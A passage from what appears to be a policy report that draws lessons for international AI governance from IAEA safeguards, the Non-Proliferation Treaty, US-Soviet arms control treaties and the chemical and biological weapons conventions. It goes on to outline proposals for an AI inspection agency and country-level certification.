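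The agency then draws a conclusion about each country. If it finds a discrepancy that the government can't explain, the agency's director general reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto these steps, and they are the same five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

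*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the American nuclear security non-profit NTI, says an agreement's viability may depend on whether the parties can detect a significant violation, how soon they detect it, and how they respond. The IAEA has some control over detection and very little over the response.

### Why detection has to be fast

The agency uses the term "significant quantity" for the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the government had already prepared everything else. The table compares these estimates with the agency's traditional goals for detecting a diversion.

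| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

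If inspectors visited a plutonium store only once a year, a government could take 8 kg the day after they left and have a bomb many months before they returned, leaving other governments no time to respond. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match the time needed to make a bomb's parts.

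For the most dangerous materials, the agency's goals don't meet this rule. A well-prepared government could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in about a week, up to three weeks before the next monthly inspection. Even if inspectors discovered this promptly, diplomats would have only days to agree on a response. Most governments would take longer than the estimates assume, because few could secretly build and test every other component in advance. Even so, more frequent inspections can't do much about a material that takes a week to convert. It is safer if a country never holds such material and uses low-enriched uranium instead, which would take at least three months to convert.

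### Iraq and the search for hidden plants

Before 1991 inspectors concentrated on the plants that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, let them into those plants and ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, the extent of which became clear only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, reports that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and that experts later thought it might have been less than a year from a test. Much of its highly enriched uranium was in reactor fuel that inspectors already knew about, but Iraq had been preparing to extract it for a bomb, and inspectors might have been too late to stop it.

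The agency responded by trying to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a country has accepted the protocol and the agency finds no sign of hidden activity, it can reach what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

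Countries can refuse the Additional Protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements had the protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 of the 182, but could not give that assurance for the other 107, or nearly 60%. Many of those countries have little or no nuclear industry, but the gap can matter. Syria had not accepted the protocol, and the agency largely missed a suspected reactor there that Israel bombed in 2007.

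Inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. They found no evidence of active programmes for weapons of mass destruction, contrary to the Bush administration's claims. The inspectors were right, but the United States government had already made up its mind, did not have to accept their findings, and invaded anyway.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the treaty. It dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991, and admitted in 1993 to having built them. Inspectors then checked whether it had kept any of the uranium it had enriched over more than a decade. They compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the remaining stock, visited former weapons sites, and found no sign that anything was missing.

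The South African case shows that inspectors can reconstruct the history of a secret programme, but the government wanted them to succeed. The Cold War was ending, South Africa's leaders were preparing to give up white minority rule, and they had little further use for the bombs. Inspectors helped make the decision to disarm credible but had no part in causing it. They did similar work in Libya after it renounced its weapons programme in 2003.

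The inspectors caught North Korea even though its government did not want to cooperate. It joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let them begin work until 1992. Their samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused them access to two sites where they might have learned more, and the Board referred it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

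Other governments therefore had more than ten years' warning, but they had no response they were willing to use, because a war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to North Korean artillery. When it left the treaty, North Korea also kept the plants and skills it had built up as a member.

### Iran before and after the strikes

Inspectors revealed much of Iran's secret nuclear work in a series of reports that began in 2003. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept closer inspection, in return for relief from sanctions. American officials expected the limits to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

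By 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Bomb makers usually want uranium enriched to about 90%.

The Persian text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) describes what happened next. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not fully cooperated since 2019 over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency insists that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement.

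Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. Libnanews reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

In September 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. That November the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran promptly account for its uranium stocks, as Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»* reported. Russia and China voted against, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

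A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear plants. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. The agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Since February, its inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station.

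Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) describes the dispute over what should happen next. The United States, France, Germany and Britain told the Board in November that Iran must let the inspectors back immediately. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones.

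None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But the strikes that damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium also left the agency unable to track the enriched uranium Iran already had. That gap has lasted about 18 months, many times longer than the agency's one-month detection goal. Other governments may notice that Iran was bombed while its declared plants were under inspection, whereas North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

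### Whether the treaty slowed the spread

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them when he spoke, and nine have them today: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Dozens of others have the money and skills to build a bomb. According to CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

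These numbers show that something restrained governments, but not that the treaty did. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he may have been too pessimistic. Countries also choose whether to join. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and the other 20 each have a 10% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year. If only the 80 sign a treaty, its members will never start a programme and outsiders often will, even though the treaty has changed nothing.

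Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to overcome this selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then matched members with non-members that were very similar in their model, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they estimated that the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

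Matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide their intentions. Suppose two countries look identical in the data, but one stays out of the treaty because its leaders have secretly decided to build a weapon. Researchers using matching would attribute the difference between them to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong a hidden factor like this would have to be to reverse their result. They found that only a large one would, though a smaller one could still make the treaty look more effective than it was.

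Of 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and researchers often disagree about when a secret programme began or ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. CSIS considers the 2016 study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can fully isolate the treaty's effect. The evidence makes a substantial effect more likely than no effect, but the sixfold difference is too uncertain to use as a measure of its size.

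### Other explanations for restraint

Many governments had less need for a bomb because they had a powerful ally. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but relied on American protection. The superpowers also put pressure on their allies. China's first test in 1964 surprised both Washington and Moscow and led them to work together on the treaty. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) model this cooperation as collusion, in which each superpower restrained the countries on its own side. CSIS finds their argument convincing for the Cold War but points out that the treaty has outlasted that period, and that France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War ended.

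The threat of American sanctions may have mattered as well. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller explains why the threat's effect is hard to measure. Leaders who expect sanctions may drop the idea of a bomb before any are imposed. Governments therefore tend to impose sanctions on the most determined countries, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

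Cost may also explain why some countries did not build nuclear weapons. A weapons programme takes money and engineers from other work, and a country that depends on foreign trade could lose much more if other countries stopped trading with it. But Pakistan and North Korea were both poor and built weapons anyway.

These explanations overlap with the treaty's effects. South Korea was exploring a bomb when it ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure, so in a statistical study the effect of that pressure could look like an effect of the treaty. Inspectors also help governments apply pressure by telling them when sanctions are justified, and they make a bomb harder to build because a government has to hide its plant from them. Treaty membership can also create domestic support for compliance, for example among power companies that would lose foreign fuel and equipment if the government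 cheated.

The treaty probably worked best when strong countries wanted to stop weaker ones from getting the bomb and used inspectors to help. This makes it a limited precedent for AI, because an AI agreement would most need to restrain the strongest countries.

### The privilege of the five

The treaty's critics argue that it made a temporary lead permanent. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, and no country can join them later. These five countries promised to negotiate towards disarmament but accepted no deadline. In January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,241 warheads, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February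 2026.

The NPT was due to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let it lapse. They also cannot change the treaty's two classes of members on their own, because any amendment needs the approval of all five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

Defenders reply that the five already had their weapons in 1968, and that without the treaty more countries would probably have them. Countries without the bomb also benefit when their neighbours don't build one, which helps explain why most of them supported extending the treaty in 1995. American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than they were in the 1980s, although that owes more to the end of the Cold War and to agreements between the two countries than to the treaty. These are good arguments for banning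 new nuclear powers, but weaker ones for letting the five make their promise to disarm so easy to postpone.

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they can adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They last adopted one in 2010. The four-week conference of 2026 ended on 22 May without one, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a central obstacle was a sentence that said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear plants. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

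Negotiators had already weakened the draft to try to reach agreement. They had removed the mention of Iran's "non-compliance", any expression of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional dispute and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Campaigners for the abolition of nuclear weapons blame the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies. Viet said more than one part of the text caused difficulties, so removing the sentence on Iran might not have been enough. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

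Members remain bound by the treaty when a review conference fails, and none left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. But inspectors depend on governments being willing to admit them and act on what they find, and in Iran's case governments could not agree on either.

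## Arms limits between rivals, from test bans to chemical weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained weaker countries, so treaties in which hostile powers limited their own weapons are a closer precedent for AI. Such treaties are rare, even though arms races waste a great deal of money. If two rivals each build a hundred missiles, they may end up no stronger against each other.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it. Inspectors who could go anywhere without notice would soon discover any cheating, so neither side would have to trust the other. This leaves the question of why states so seldom allow such inspections.

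### How inspection can make a state less safe

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can prevent arms agreements by revealing too much. A team that visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns where the radars and command posts are, and its government could use that knowledge to plan an attack. A workable agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but what inspectors learn must not tempt their own government to attack or start building arms itself. Sometimes no amount of inspection meets both requirements, and the states go on arming.

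In their model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches. If the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites, an agreement can survive when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A year of secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. G is how much more the cheating state would get from success than from a breakdown of the agreement, and δ is again the weight on next year's income. The left side is what the cheating state risks. S is the total that the agreement saves the two states, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices a year of work that has not yet succeeded.

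Suppose again that two evenly matched states dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each of them 10, and δ is 0.9. A secret programme costs 1 a year and has a 10% chance each year of raising the cheat's chance of winning a war from 50% to 90%. Without an agreement the rival would tolerate the programme, so an agreement saves only the programme's expected cost, about 5.3. For the agreement to hold, the rival needs roughly a 50% chance each year of detecting the programme. If success would raise the cheat's chance of winning only to 70%, an 8% yearly chance of detection is enough. But if the original programme had a 12% yearly chance of success instead of 10%, the rival would need a 74% chance of detecting it each year.

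When spies and satellites can't do that job well, the state has to admit inspectors. In the same example, an agreement that relies on inspectors fails if they would learn enough to raise their own side's odds of winning a war above about 67%.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection carried no such danger, however tempting it was to cheat. Enough inspection would expose cheating at once, and the other side could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of the model, though they say a modest number would not change the results.

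The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to search more places more closely. It is also worse when inspectors would be near other secrets. Inspectors can check a ban on making bomb-grade uranium or plutonium by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, since a government could do the work quickly and pass it off as ordinary explosives testing.

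### Dafoe's conditions for cooperation

Political scientists have suggested other conditions. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, conjectures that great powers are more likely to cooperate over advanced AI when:

- both see a strong interest in an agreement
- they already trust each other
- they agree on what compliance means, which is easier if the agreement is simple
- anyone can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly
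- a state loses little if its rival cheats, for example because a breakout takes a long time
- neither has much to gain by cheating

Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other technologies on the last four conditions. He saw more hope in the first, if governments came to fear a catastrophe, and in the relatively cooperative relations between China and the West in 2018. He did not say how much each condition matters, but the main agreements of the past century give some indication.

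| Agreement | What it limited | How states checked | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors | In force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Five-year term |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites each and later one | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
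| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | In force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites and each other's inspectors | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads each | Satellites and each other's inspectors | Expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | An international inspectorate | In force |
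| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Satellites and each other's inspectors | Expired in 2026 |

### Weapons that a rival could count from outside

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty thought inspectors were "clearly unnecessary" for counting them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Allied inspectors had done this job in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to admit inspectors itself, because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise of protection. American officials worried about what Japan would learn through inspections about US defences in the Philippines.

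The test ban of 1963 followed the same pattern. Aircraft outside a country could collect radioactive debris from a test in the air, but instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, the Soviet Union thought compulsory visits would amount to espionage. The two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The ban greatly reduced fallout, but both superpowers continued testing underground and carried out most of their tests after 1963.

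Satellites then let each side count many more of the other's weapons. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces but failed to agree, and in 1972 they accepted a similar limit in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. Another explanation is that the United States had several times as many long-range missiles in 1964, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up. The satellite explanation is plausible, but both conditions changed between the two negotiations, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each mattered.

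SALT I also limited only part of the arms race. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, but not the warheads inside a missile. The agreement left warheads unlimited, and both sides added thousands by fitting several to each missile.

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences, which might have tempted a state to strike first, hoping to stop the retaliation. In 1983, American satellites detected a Soviet radar that broke the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. The United States could tolerate this delay because one radar did not upset the nuclear balance, but a six-year argument over a secret AI project could be far more dangerous.

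The superpowers signed both 1972 agreements while arming opposite sides in Vietnam. Trust therefore seems less important than the other items on Dafoe's list, at least when each side can see for itself what the other is doing.

### When states let inspectors in

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors and refusing them full access. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life. The United States was helping his opponents plot against him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American leaders took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

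Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings support the claim about inspection better than the claim about the war, because the United States invaded while inspectors were reporting no active programmes.

The INF Treaty is their main example of success. The missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded access to almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union expected the inspectors to study its other weapons too. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have gained access to stealth and radar technology.

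In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed that inspectors watch one missile factory on each side. They designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments understood that some violations might go undetected. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

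The Soviet leadership had changed as well as the sensor. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the military, and his government concluded that the generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The inspection plan made an agreement safer, but reaching one may have required a leader who already wanted it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly treats adversaries' willingness to negotiate as a separate problem from verification.

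Rivals can sometimes develop inspection methods together before they agree on limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured underground explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests.

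START I extended inspections to long-range weapons. Under its counting rules, each side had more than 10,000 deployed warheads in 1990 and fewer than 6,000 by the end of 2001. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) argues that verified agreements like these helped keep the arms race from getting worse. The end of the Cold War also explains part of the reduction.

The INF Treaty provided for inspections only until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

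### The end of New START

An inspection that is safe when a treaty begins can become dangerous if relations worsen. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending the data required by the treaty, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although both countries said they were still keeping to the numerical limits.

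New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, called the treaty a "bad deal" and asked for a new one that included China. Russian officials wanted any wider treaty to cover Britain and France too. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

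Six months later a source in Russia's foreign ministry told the newspaper Kommersant that there were no contacts on the subject. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) also reports that Russia had promised to stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, told the paper he knew of no sign that the United States had exceeded them, though it was preparing to expand its arsenal. Each side can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but checking how many warheads each missile carries is much harder without inspectors.

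On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's own statement omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still holds that position. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

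The United States does not want to limit itself while China builds up its arsenal, and China does not want limits that would keep it far behind. Better inspection would not settle this dispute. An AI agreement between two leading states would face the same difficulty if a third were catching up.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The chemical and biological conventions each ban a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical one has an inspectorate. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed. All eight countries that declared stockpiles have destroyed them, about 72,000 tonnes in total. The last finished in July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline.

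Inspectors could only confirm the destruction of stocks they knew about. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The next year, a Soviet-designed nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia vetoed the renewal of a separate UN inquiry, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. As with the IAEA, inspectors could establish much of what had happened but could not make governments respond.

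The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet government expanded its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Russia did not admit the programme's existence until 1992.

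Other differences between the two conventions weaken the apparent case for an inspectorate. A useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes, while a laboratory can grow a biological weapon from a small sample using equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspectors might therefore have missed much of the Soviet biological programme. The chemical convention also came after the Cold War, by which time Moscow had already accepted inspections in other treaties.

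In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) adds that some powerful countries agreed to both bans because they had more effective weapons. He thinks the chemical ban got inspectors because soldiers considered chemical weapons more useful in battle. If so, governments chose to inspect the weapon they worried about more, so comparing the two bans' results doesn't reliably show how much an inspectorate achieves.

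The trade-off between transparency and security also affected the design of both conventions. In 1984 the US defence secretary's office wanted a chemical weapons ban to give inspectors unimpeded access to every government site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that Soviet inspectors could then enter unrelated secret facilities. In 1991 the United States passed up a chance to inspect Russia's biological laboratories, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, according to a study by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman quote.

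Trager thinks a ban can be useful even if a major power violates it. Few governments now admit to having biological weapons, and scientists can't openly work on them. That probably slows their development, though nobody knows how many countries would have built them without the Biological Weapons Convention.

### What these cases imply for a central body

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without a central inspectorate. They monitored each other with their own satellites and, later, their own inspectors, and took complaints to joint commissions. Each had the means and a strong motive to watch the other closely. Two countries that lead in AI might be able to limit it in the same way.

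This arrangement becomes unwieldy as more countries join. If each of ten states inspected all the others, they would need 90 sets of inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members would need 37,056. A common inspectorate needs only one set for each member, and it also serves countries that can't afford their own satellites.

A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each side was complying could also ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. This would be valuable in AI data centres, which hold many secrets that have nothing to do with a treaty. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report cheating and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq gives governments reason to doubt that they would.

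Some historians and political scientists think that power explains more of the history of arms control than inspection does. Trager writes that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance from challengers. Maurer (2018) finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and American advantage together in the ABM Treaty. If they are right, many agreements need a safe method of inspection, but that alone is not enough to produce one. Leading states would also have to expect a limit on AI to preserve their position, or fear an uncontrolled race more than they valued their lead.

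NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. But the United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, so this is not always true.

The choice of examples also makes arms control look easier than it is. Treaties leave texts and inspectors' reports, while proposals that a government dropped after a few meetings are easy to overlook. *AI and Arms Control*, a 2022 report from the think tank CNAS, tries to correct for this by cataloguing attempts at arms control since ancient times, but a catalogue of attempts leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit. Coe and Vaynman examine failures too, and the arms races they study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. However, they chose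 those races for their variety, so the sample can't show how often rivals who want an agreement reach one.

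## Proposals for an AI inspection agency or a treaty to halt development

The idea of an international AI inspectorate became popular in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of Superintelligence*, a post suggesting that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence. Other researchers have worked out more detailed designs, some of which would let AI development continue under supervision, while others would stop it at a fixed level.

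### Four kinds of institution

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, group the tasks that an international body might take on into four models.

| Institution | Function | A precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on AI's opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
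| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | Persuading states to join, and keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI or distribute it, especially to poorer societies | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Useful systems can also do harm |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers compute and access to advanced models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models, and drawing researchers away from those companies |

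The Governance Organization is the closest to an inspectorate. Ho and colleagues think it would be very hard to monitor AI adequately across major geopolitical divides, although the great powers might share an interest in safety. They don't say how to persuade states to join. The more detailed designs differ most in how they would do this, using trade, access to chips or the threat of force.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

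*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. A core group of states could found it and admit others later. National regulators would license and inspect companies, while the IAIO would check that each country had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them.

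Aviation already works much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results. If the American regulator finds that a country does not meet the organization's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States.

Under one version of the AI standards, each country would require licences for:

- models whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform
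- companies that use more than a set amount of compute to train models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects

A country that failed its audit would not get a certificate, or would lose the one it had. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on its AI, and could stop selling it advanced chips. In the stronger version, a country would have to write these bans into its own laws to stay certified. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, so each government hopes another will do it. Under this plan, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act to prevent it. It would not depend on the UN Security Council, so no permanent member could veto it. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others which found that treaties with a trade component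 were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

The design also eases the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. International inspectors would monitor a company directly only if its government asked them to, as a small country without a capable regulator might. But the IAIO would depend on American and Chinese regulators to report violations by their own leading companies.

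Enforcement against a great power would be weak. Other countries lose little by banning a small state's airlines, but if the United States or China lost its certificate, those countries would have to give up part of their trade with one of the world's two largest economies. Customs officers would also find it much harder to identify a product made with uncertified AI than an uncertified airline. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to work for software, and that if a few key markets left, others might follow, and the compulsory bans would become voluntary or the agreement would collapse.

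They answer that the great powers do share some interests, such as preventing a global catastrophe and stopping smaller groups from threatening them with freely available models. To keep the great powers involved, they suggest giving the most advanced AI states more say, perhaps by reserving seats for them on the governing board, as the IAEA does. The seats would go to whichever states were most advanced at the time, so a country that caught up could claim one. But a board on which the United States and China had reserved seats would be less likely to take away either country's certificate.

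The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into its armed forces. Trager and colleagues reply that they expect serious risks to appear first in private companies, which do most of the advanced work. They also think a civilian agency could test methods for later use in military agreements. This reply works well for the risks of accidents and misuse but poorly for a race towards a decisive strategic advantage, since a government seeking one would have good reason to put the project under military command.

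### An IAEA for AI and a treaty on chips

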